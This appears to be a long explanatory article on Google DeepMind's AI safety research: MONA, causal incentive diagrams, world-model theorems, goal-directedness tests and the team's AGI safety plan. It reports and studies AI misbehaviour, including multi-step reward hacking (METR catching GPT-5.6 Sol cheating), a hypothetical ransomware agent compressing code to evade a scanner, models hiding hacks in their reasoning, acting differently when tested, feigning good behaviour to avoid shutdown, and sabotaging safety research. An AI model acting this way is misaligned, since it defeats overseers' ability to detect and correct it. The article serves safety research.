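MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, so the designer has to decide how much an agent may do before someone judges it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. This might allow long steps for a weak agent but could severely limit a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how severely.

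Very short steps are also a problem, since an overseer can hardly tell whether one click is wise. In the discussion of the blog post, the researchers suggested giving a computer-using agent perhaps 100 such actions per step. Lindner advised designers to choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people couldn't undo. He would find that length by working out how a model could do harm in an hour or a day and by testing how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. Better oversight would allow longer steps. Filan pointed out that the right length also depends on the kind of harm, because flattering the overseer takes almost no time.

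### Advice against using it yet

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers not train their current systems with MONA. They thought those systems were too weak and the stakes too low to justify the loss in performance. They advised improving monitoring first. In a reply to readers in early 2025, they wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, "let alone multi step reward hacking".

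That premise has weakened since June 2026, when METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in ways that could take several steps. METR's results don't show which part of the model's training led to this, so they can't show that MONA would have prevented it.

The paper also says when its advice should change. In the researchers' example, a company trains an agent to make money using a computer, and the agent discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. A simple scanner for malicious code would catch this. But if the company then includes the scanner's verdicts in the reward in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The researchers compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a weak drug leaves the hardiest bacteria alive. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, even from an overseer who had never thought of the trick. The researchers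 suggest using MONA early wherever a developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They think it may become necessary more widely once models look able to copy themselves.

A reader asked why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked. The researcher who replied declined to speculate in public about his employer, but said he could suggest improvements to any lab, however competent. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether they have adopted it since. The MONA paper itself leaves out proprietary details of its RL procedure, and the team said it couldn't release the loan data directly. Heath chose the grid world partly because its code was public.

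In the same discussion, the researchers said the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would take up MONA. Lindner most wanted to see it tested on realistic tasks and on models that reason at length before answering. Developers often reward such a model only for its final answer, so odd or misleading reasoning could be a multi-step hack. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good, while still training on the final answer, might only teach the model to hide the hack.

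## 2022–2026: the causal research that continued

MONA applied the causal theory of 2021, but by 2025 the researchers who had developed that theory were working on a different problem. An incentive diagram describes an agent whose goal the designer has written down. From 2022 these researchers studied what an observer could learn about a system by experimenting on it, without knowing its goal or how it works inside. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that this research explores how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions.

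### Finding an agent by experiment

A causal influence diagram needs a decision node, and the person drawing it usually just chose one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test for agents. By its definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy once its actions came to have different effects. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. An earlier definition, based only on whether an objective gives a short description of what a system does, could wrongly include the rock.

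In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3, so it goes right. Suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and lets it practise. Choosing left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, and the mouse switches. It also switches if the ice stays the same and the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left.

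Kenton and colleagues record such results by adding a second layer to the diagram. Every variable gets a *mechanism*, a node for the rule that sets it. The mechanism of the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. If changing one mechanism changes another while all the rest stay fixed, an arrow runs from the first to the second. Here, arrows run from the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese to the decision rule. Each change has to last for many runs so that the mouse can learn about it. Pushing the mouse to the left once, after it has finished learning, gives it no chance to adapt.

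Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal and its decision. In the first, the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese is not a means to anything else, so it is the utility. In the second, the experimenter makes the mouse's landing place independent of its choice. The decision rule then stops responding to changes in the ice or the cheese. It had therefore responded only because the choice could affect the outcome, which makes the choice a decision.

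The researchers proved that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set every mechanism at will, which is feasible in a software simulation but rarely outside one.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it would keep working as before if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the RL training process as an agent but usually not the trained policy, because only retraining would change the policy. A language model that revises its plan after reading that a tool now works differently would come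 closer to being an agent by itself.

The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the diagram, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the procedure treats them as a single agent.

### A correction to the incentive diagrams

The second layer revealed a weakness in the earlier incentive analysis. The ordinary diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks doesn't show how its developers built the predictor. Suppose they fitted it to data from past users. If posts began to affect people's opinions differently, the data would change, which would change the predictor and then what the recommender shows. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, which by the new definition suggests that it influences them on purpose.

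Kenton and colleagues wrote that the example casts doubt on whether incentives can be reliably read off a graph. They concluded that the method is trustworthy only when no mechanism except the agents' decision rules responds to another. Two of them, Everitt and Farquhar, had published work that relied on the method.

The same caution applies to MONA, whose main theorem uses this kind of diagram. If an overseer learned what to approve from the results of the agent's earlier runs, the approval rule would depend on how later states come about, and a diagram of a single run would not show that dependence.

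In 2019 Christiano privately raised a related problem about actor-critic RL. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent looks reasonable but misses the system's influence on the world. The 2022 procedure identifies two agents, the actor and the critic, so the criteria for a single agent don't apply. A coarser diagram that merges them gives the expected result, an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

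### What a robust agent must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that copes with a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, a representation of causes and effects. Many AI systems cope with new tasks without being given such a model, which had left open the possibility that they rely on some shortcut instead. The paper received an honourable mention for best paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference.

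They call a change to the environment a *shift*, σ (sigma). A shift can fix a variable at some value, alter it by a set rule, or apply several such changes at random in given proportions. The agent knows which shift is in force and uses a policy π_σ. Suppose that under every shift

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | best policy for σ] − δ

where U is the utility and δ (delta) is the regret, the most utility the agent ever loses compared with the best policy. The agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes. For each variable v with direct causes c, the recovered probability P′ satisfies

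|P′(v | c) − P(v | c)| ≤ g(δ)

where g(0) = 0 and g grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. An agent with no regret therefore reveals the exact model, including which variable causes which.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose Mr Jones scores 1 if he carries an umbrella in the rain or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. He carries it whenever the chance of rain is above one half. A researcher who can see only what he does wants to know how likely rain is when the air pressure is low. She fixes the pressure at low, and he takes the umbrella. She then replaces a random share of these days with days on which she keeps the weather dry, tells him the proportions, and raises the share until he leaves the umbrella at home. Suppose he switches when 5/7 of the days are still low-pressure days. The chance of rain must then be one half, so

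5/7 × P(rain | low pressure) = 1/2

which gives a probability of 0.7. With high pressure, the same method gives 0.2. The two numbers differ, so pressure affects rain. Finally she leaves the pressure alone and finds by the same method that it rains on 40% of ordinary days. The pressure must then be low on 40% of days, because 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.

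The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the things its utility depends on, just as an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. This excludes most RL.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
- The researcher knows the agent's utility function.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

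Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility that depends on the same variables. An agent that learned to do one task under many conditions would therefore know what it needed for other tasks in that environment. They suggest this may help explain how general ability can come from narrow training. It would also mean that an agent with the wrong goal could be as competent as one with the right goal.

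The theorem offers an answer to the old objection that nobody knows how to draw an incentive diagram for a complicated system. If a sufficiently robust agent must have learned the causal model, developers could in principle extract it from the agent. Richens and Everitt tried this in 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how errors in the extracted model depended on the agent's regret.

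This is still far from extracting a diagram from a chatbot. No existing system is known to cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal part of the model. "Learned" here means that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices under all the shifts. A neural network need not store or consult anything like a diagram. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. If cause can't be distinguished from effect in the training data, the agent won't be robust.

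*Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), covers the excluded case in which the agent's decision affects the environment.

### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps, with many goals in place of many shifts. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A *world model* is an estimate P̂(s′ | s, a) of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

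A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to either carry out the steps of a repair or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. The researchers assume that for every goal up to depth n

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is now a failure rate between 0 and 1. The agent's policy then determines a world model whose error for each transition probability P is at most

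√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an agent does as well as possible on all goals up to depth 51, its world model must estimate the probability of a transition that happens half the time to within 0.1. The same is true of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on all goals up to depth 501. So even an agent that fails most of its long tasks can need an accurate world model.

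The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two outcomes. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a bolt with an unknown probability. A researcher tells the robot either to turn left and then pick up at most k bolts in ten tries, or to turn right and then pick up more than k. The robot does best by choosing the more likely result. If it turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards, the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect robot may choose the less likely result, but only when the two are close enough in probability to keep it within its failure rate. Goals with more tries give a finer estimate.

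Unlike much of economic theory, the theorem doesn't assume that the agent has consistent preferences, and it applies regardless of the agent's architecture or training. In experiments, the researchers extracted accurate world models even from agents that badly violated the competence assumption. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

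The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, an agent that is perfect up to depth 51 could be wrong by 0.006, six times the true probability. Such rare events may be the important ones for safety, and an agent can be very competent without knowing how likely they are. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues the goals people give it. An agent that hid its abilities or pursued other goals would make misleading bets.

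Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must reach with its next action without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Skill at one-step goals alone is therefore no evidence of a world model. A language model trained with MONA may still have one, because it learned a great deal before RL began and because the overseer's approval can reward it for the early steps of long plans.

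By 2026 other researchers were building on the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses agents that see only part of the state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) pursues similar theorems for decisions under uncertainty. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and uses it to argue for training a language model specifically to predict how an agent's environment will respond. This argument goes further than the theorem, because if every general agent already contains a world model, developers might get one simply by training a general agent.

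### Separating effort from ability

The theorems describe what capable agents must know, but an agent may not use everything it knows. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how far language models use their abilities to achieve a given goal. A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them well but not do so. Earlier measures often counted both as weak goal-directedness.

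They define goal-directedness (GD) as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

GD is 1 for a model that does as well as its abilities allow, even if it doesn't solve the task perfectly, and 0 for a model that does no better than chance. For example, if two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model could reach 17 cm by using its abilities fully but its towers average 16 cm, its GD is 0.5.

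The researchers estimated each model's full ability from simpler subtasks. They asked the model to estimate the height of a single block, which it could measure any number of times. Each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height. They recorded the errors in the model's final estimates, then simulated a tower-builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. They used the average over 10,000 simulations as the model's score at full ability.

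The four main tasks used three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower of two.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible and state the answer.
- *Plan and execute*: build the two towers as well. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
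- *Combined*: do the same without being given the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, although they had measured more carefully when finding a block's height was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the full score of 1. Both seemed to fall short on information gathering and the combined task, but the gaps were too small to be sure. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across the tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

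The method depends on the models trying hard in the subtasks. If a model measured carelessly there too, its ability estimate would be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. Combining several skills may also be a skill in itself, in which case a low score might partly reflect a missing ability. The researchers checked that the scores weren't just a result of models doing worse in longer conversations. They excluded models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The results therefore don't cover the kind of model that has since become standard.

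Everitt and colleagues point out that less than full goal-directedness isn't necessarily a flaw, since many ethical rules require it. Making money is good, for example, but not by fraud. They cite path-specific objectives, a 2022 method that makes an agent ignore some of the ways it could raise its score. Developers could use the measure to build more autonomous agents, or to notice when a model is becoming too goal-directed.

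*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour, because the researchers doubt that behaviour alone can separate ability from goals. They changed a language-model agent's tasks in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that kept the difficulty the same and to tasks that required intermediate goals, but it varied with difficulty, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals distracted the agent. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to test whether it contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

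### Towards a "behavioural interpretability"

Shah and Farquhar hope to develop the theorems and the tests into a general theory of "behavioural interpretability", with practical tools for AI agents. Unlike mechanistic interpretability, this approach would infer an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour. As of July 2026, the theory was still a plan.

Richens and colleagues describe a relationship between goals, world models and policies that makes such a theory hard to build. A planner works out a policy from a goal and a world model. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the goal from the policy and the world model, and the 2025 theorem recovers the world model from the policy and the goal. An observer has to know two of the three to find the third. An observer of a language model in use sees only its behaviour, and both its goal and its world model may differ from what the developers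 intended.

Observers can infer the wrong goal from a model's behaviour if they are mistaken about what the model believes. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they realised they were being tested, because they thought the test was about strategic ability rather than alignment. An observer who assumed that the models believed the situation was real would have inferred a worse goal from the same behaviour. The 2022 method for discovering agents does not assume a goal, but it requires far more control over the agent's world than an observer of a deployed model has.

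### Who did the work

The team's outside collaborators on causal research included members of the Causal Incentives Working Group, according to Shah and colleagues. Their joint work covered intention and instrumental goals, ways to reduce deception by AI systems, and the links between causal models and theories of rational decision. Other outside collaborators included a researcher at Imperial College London, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on discovering agents, and researchers at the University of Chicago and the non-profit SaferAI, who co-wrote the goal-directedness study.

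The table lists the main theoretical and experimental work of six researchers, although several of the papers contain both.

| Researcher | Theory | Experiments | Affiliation and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Corrupted rewards (2017), incentive diagrams (2019–2021), discovering agents (2022), both world-model theorems (2024, 2025) | Goal-directedness in language models (2025) | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
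| Zachary Kenton | Discovering agents (2022) | Goal misgeneralization (2022), debate (2024) | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Corrupted rewards (2017), reward tampering (2019) | Goal misgeneralization (2022) | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Path-specific objectives (2022), discovering agents (2022) | Detecting false answers by language models (2024), MONA (2025) | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
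| Jonathan Uesato | Decoupled approval (2020) | REALab (2020), feedback on maths solutions (2022), goal misgeneralization (2022) | DeepMind, 2022 |
| Ramana Kumar | Reward tampering (2019), discovering agents (2022) | REALab (2020), feedback on maths solutions (2022), goal misgeneralization (2022) | DeepMind, 2022 |

The affiliations come from papers and team posts of the dates shown, so those for Uesato and Kumar are four years old and may be out of date. Farquhar began work on the 2022 paper on discovering agents while at DeepMind and was at Oxford when it appeared.

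Kenton comes closest to having moved from theory to experiments, since his work on debate followed his causal definition of agents. But he also worked on the goal misgeneralization experiments in 2022, the year that definition appeared. Kumar led experiments with REALab two years before he co-wrote the paper containing the definition. Everitt worked on causal theory throughout, and he published experiments on language models in April 2025, two months before the second world-model theorem came out.

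## 2025–2026: how the team's plans weigh theory against experiment

In April 2025, while Everitt and his collaborators were proving theorems about world models, their team published a plan that left most long-term theory out of its scope. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind means to prevent AGI from causing *severe harm*, an incident large enough to significantly harm humanity. Its 30 authors include Everitt, Krakovna, Kenton and Farquhar, several of whom had built the theory of incentives.

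The plan deals with people who deliberately misuse AI systems and with systems that knowingly cause harm against their developers' wishes. To address the second danger, the team wants to train models to have the intended goals, and to monitor them and restrict their access in case the training fails.

### Acting before the evidence is in

For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues recommend releasing it in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They argue that early rules can backfire, and give the example of airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But this approach doesn't work for a harm that has to be prevented the first time. For example, Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by calculation.

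Acting early has its own drawback, which the researchers call the *evidence dilemma*. Developers must choose safeguards before they know much about the systems that will need them, so some safeguards will turn out to be useless or even harmful. As a compromise, the team works now on risks whose causes it can already foresee and puts off work on the others until there is more evidence.

Where experiments were too dangerous, the Manhattan Project's scientists successfully relied on theory, because they had well-tested physics to calculate with. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how trained neural networks behave.

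One risk the team put off is *goal drift*. A system that reasons at length while people are using it might revise its basic concepts and, with them, its goals, which would undo what its developers had trained into it. The researchers thought this was some way off, partly because AI systems were much worse than people at learning new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Leading models now score highly on the original version, which weakens one of the reasons for waiting, though it doesn't show that their goals drift. Shah and colleagues had asked developers to keep monitoring how well models learn new skills so that they would notice when the risk became more plausible.

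### Five assumptions about how AGI will arrive

The plan rests on five assumptions:

- *The current paradigm continues.* Developers will go on improving AI through learning and search, with more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
- *There is no human ceiling.* AI systems won't stop improving when they match the most capable people.
- *Timelines are uncertain.* A system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly exist by 2030, or take much longer.
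- *Progress may accelerate.* AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would do the research faster still.
- *Progress is approximately continuous.* General abilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort.

The assumption about the paradigm is loose. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on this part of the paper, discussed it with Filan (2025) in the AXRP podcast episode *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He said the assumption would still hold if the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, were replaced, but not if AI were built by copying human brains into computers.

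Shah and colleagues compare many forecasts to argue that AI timelines are uncertain. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2061. The forecast was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. Shah and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts did no better than anyone else.

The argument for acceleration uses a model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort. The growth rate of A is

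(1/A) × dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. More efficient software gets more research out of the same machines, so I = cA, and the growth rate becomes

θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Suppose λ − β is 0.5 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next takes about 8.5 months and the one after that 6. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so the model predicts unlimited efficiency after 41 months. Real progress would run into some other limit first, but people would have very little time to react.

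The outcome therefore depends on whether the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where one study estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too imprecise to rule out a value above 1. In four other areas of software the typical estimate was above 1, but also too uncertain to settle the question. The model overestimates speed because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it because it assumes that nobody buys more computers. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for.

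### Why these assumptions favour methods for today's training

If powerful AI might arrive soon and then improve quickly, developers need safeguards they can put in place at short notice. Shah and colleagues therefore take what they call an "anytime" approach, concentrating on methods that fit easily into how companies already train models.

The team chose its methods on the assumption that learning remains central. A system that learns needs a reliable signal of whether its actions are good, so the plan starts with amplified oversight. That signal will take a lot of resources to produce, and it covers only the situations that come up in training. The team therefore also wants to search for cases in which models fail, train on those cases, and use lightweight monitors that pass suspicious behaviour on to more careful ones.

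The researchers acknowledge that some other approaches could offer "more robust, general theoretical guarantees", but write that "it is unclear that they will be ready in time". The more empirical methods would be ready sooner but have "rough edges".

Besides lack of time, the case against theory depends on AI abilities growing smoothly. A theorem about all agents is valuable mainly because it covers systems that nobody can test yet. If growth is smooth, researchers can test a method on each new model and repair it before the next one arrives. The plan then "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems", only to those that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale. In *rohin shah on agi safety*, a forum post about his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah says the team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He says the team isn't limited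 to either knowing how to align a superintelligence or doing nothing.

Shah and colleagues recommend some "research bets that pay out over longer periods of time", such as *agent foundations* (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), formal methods for proving that software behaves correctly, and the science of deep learning. They left these areas out of the plan because they weren't confident that the work was mature enough to add value, but said they would include them given sufficient evidence. That standard is hard for theory to meet, because it is difficult to show with current systems that a theory about future ones is useful.

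The team had already had a similar disappointment with its work on *grokking*, in which a neural network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The researchers found an explanation and used it to predict several effects that nobody had seen before. They had also hoped that understanding training better would make AI safer, but by August 2024 they reported that this had mostly not happened. They stopped investing in the area.

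### What the plan keeps from the theory of incentives

The plan still includes the work on incentives, under the heading "limited optimization". The aim is to build agents that don't exploit a faulty reward even when nobody can detect the exploit.

One way to deal with corrupted rewards is to make an agent optimise less hard. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues proposed doing this by quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the good options. In 2025 he and his co-authors rejected it because it weakens the agent's planning everywhere, not only where the reward is wrong.

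Another way is to train an agent to act as if it were less certain about the world. For instance, it could minimise its worst possible regret. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road that always needs 25 minutes, or try a bridge that takes 10 minutes if it is open and 60 if it is closed. Trying the bridge when it is closed wastes 35 minutes compared with the road, while taking the road when the bridge is open wastes only 15, so the robot takes the road. This keeps the robot from relying too much on a guess about the bridge, but makes it slower whenever the bridge is open. Shah and colleagues think researchers may be able to reduce this loss of performance.

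The third option is to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, as MONA does. The researchers describe this approach, myopic training with approval, as the one notable exception among methods that mostly haven't been tested in frontier AI systems. Its tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash on artificial tasks, so the evidence for it is still limited.

MONA does less well in the part of the plan about safety cases. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers of current models can argue that their systems aren't capable of severe harm, but Shah and colleagues expect this argument to stop working soon. Developers could then argue that their monitoring would catch any harmful action in time.

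The researchers also describe a more speculative argument, in which a developer shows that training gave the system no incentive to pursue harmful intermediate goals, such as gaining power. Causal influence diagrams were designed to determine whether such incentives exist. The researchers think this evidence could significantly raise confidence in a model, although it might not be enough alone. They see goal misgeneralization as a major obstacle.

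Shah and colleagues doubt that a developer could collect convincing evidence that myopic training helped in a particular case, because it helps most when nobody would have noticed the problem. The MONA experiments could show a benefit only because the researchers knew which behaviour was the hack. A proof doesn't require anyone to recognise the hack, but it has the usual limits of a causal diagram.

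### If abilities jump after all

Much of the case for experiments depends on approximate continuity, the assumption that AI capabilities improve without large, sudden jumps. Shah and colleagues allow for some surprises, as long as they are small, rare and confined to narrow skills. They cite studies showing that scores averaged over many tasks rise fairly predictably with computing power. One study predicted such scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold.

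Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but the jump can come from how researchers measure them, even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a correct answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with the same probability, independently of the others. If this probability rises from 50% to 80%, then 90%, then 98%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 35%, then 82%.

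Shah and colleagues don't think this explanation fully defends their assumption. Users care whether the whole answer is right, so for them the jump is real. Researchers may also choose the smoother measure only after they have seen the jump. The team found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. One was GPT-3 on maths word problems, after its developer had increased computing power more than tenfold.

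If a large, general jump did occur, tests on one model would be a poor guide to the next, and the risks the team had put off could arrive before anyone had a defence. The researchers concede that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they would very probably have missed some major problem. Theoretical guarantees would apply to systems nobody has tested, but only if somebody had already finished the theory. The possibility of such a jump is therefore a reason to put more work into long-term theory now, as insurance.

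Abilities could also grow smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. The hypothetical system in the team's 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, which behaves well only to avoid being shut down, might improve a little with each version until it could get away with misbehaving. Testing each version would not reveal the problem beforehand, because all the earlier versions would pass. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, reports that Shah accepts that there is some risk of such a change when AI systems become powerful enough to take over. Shah still expects to see problems coming, because researchers can already practise on the underlying challenges, such as overseeing systems that know more than their overseers. Wiblin challenged Shah's case for optimism.

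If the paradigm assumption failed because current methods stopped producing better AI, much of the team's research would no longer be useful, but it would also no longer be needed. If it failed because a new method replaced current methods, Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally rethink the approach.

### Progress too fast for people

Outsiders praised the paper's frankness more readily than its plan. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival AI company Anthropic, praised DeepMind for being honest about misalignment. He was puzzled that such worrying statements from AI companies drew so little attention.

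Filan thought most of the paper would be familiar to anyone who followed the field, and asked Albanie what it was for. Albanie answered that writing down the assumptions had forced the researchers to ask what evidence they had for them and when they would need to abandon them.

Filan's main objection was that people might not be able to design safeguards fast enough. The continuity assumption is about research effort and computing power, not calendar time. If developers must design new safeguards each time research effort doubles, and AI systems do the research, they might need new ones every three days, and later every day and a half. People can't run an experiment, interpret it and build a safeguard that quickly, even if progress is smooth relative to effort.

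Albanie replied that the team would measure how good models were at AI research and reassess the risks at shorter and shorter intervals. He agreed that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work. He said the developers would have to stop if they couldn't be confident in the next set of safeguards.

Filan pointed out that this made the plan depend heavily on automated safety research, although the paper says that automating such research isn't the main target. Albanie explained that the team currently spreads its effort over several approaches but would concentrate on automation if progress accelerated.

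In what Shah and colleagues call *bootstrapping*, each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. This works only if the developers have given the first generation the right goals. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it wouldn't make the model do its best at safety research, and the research would be so new that people might not notice if the model sabotaged it.

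Stopping is also more complicated than it sounds in Albanie's reply. Shah and colleagues write that if one incautious company races ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little. They regard governance as at least as important as the technical work, but leave it outside the plan. So the part of the plan for when experiments become too slow depends on agreements the team can't make by itself.

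### From conceptual work to Gemini

In August 2024, a reader of the team's research summary argued that the team should spend most of its time fixing present safety problems, such as users tricking chatbots into giving harmful answers. The reader complained that researchers had proposed debate six years earlier but had only now tried it and found that it didn't work as expected. Shorter cycles of trial and error, the reader argued, would produce more safety.

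A member of the team disagreed, saying that other groups at Google DeepMind already did this work and that most of it had little to do with the problems the team studied, especially misalignment. The researcher guessed that focusing only on it would make research progress about ten times slower. The researcher thought some practical work was worthwhile, because it can expose problems nobody had thought of and because the team would eventually have to put its ideas into practice, but did not want it to be the team's main activity "at least while models are still not that capable". In the same reply, the researcher defended debate on theoretical grounds and rejected simply improving whatever already works.

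By July 2026 the team's view had changed. Shah and Farquhar wrote that it was now "fully in the midgame" and concentrating more on getting its work into Google's products. They explained why it had previously avoided Gemini's daily priorities. That work took a lot of effort, and the problems had seemed poor analogies for future risks. They gave three reasons for the change:

- Current models are probably similar enough to future systems that can greatly speed up AI research. Progress in aligning today's models therefore has a good chance of carrying over.
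- Choices that developers make now may shape later systems. For example, whether people will be able to read future models' reasoning may depend on how companies train models today.
- If AI develops quickly, near-future versions of Gemini may themselves drive AI research, so those versions need to be aligned.

The 2024 comment had allowed for this, since it applied only while models were not very capable. The larger change is in how far the team thinks lessons from present models apply to later systems. Shah and Farquhar present this view as a judgement and cite no experiment that tests it. It would be hard to test before those systems exist.

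The case for practical work on today's models can be reconciled with what Shah told 80,000 Hours, that success with these models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. The two views may concern different systems. Today's lessons might apply to the first models that do AI research well, and those models might then help to align stronger ones. The practical work would then depend on bootstrapping, which has the difficulties that Shah and colleagues had described a year earlier.

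Shah told Wiblin that the process of building a commercial model has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, and that changing it to improve one of them, such as safety, affects others in ways nobody anticipated. He thinks that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely, and that putting safety work into practice inside a company is harder than deciding what work to do.

### Studying how Gemini gets its behaviour

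Deep Alignment, a fairly new group within the team, looks for projects whose results are likely to apply to future systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into use. In some of its work, the group analyses *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Post-training often includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning.

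The group's article "SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties" compares how different parts of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning (SFT), influence Gemini's safety. The comparison matters for the theory of incentives, which analyses what a training reward encourages an agent to do, and for MONA, which changes only the rewards. If much of a model's behaviour comes from imitating examples, a diagram of its rewards omits an important cause.

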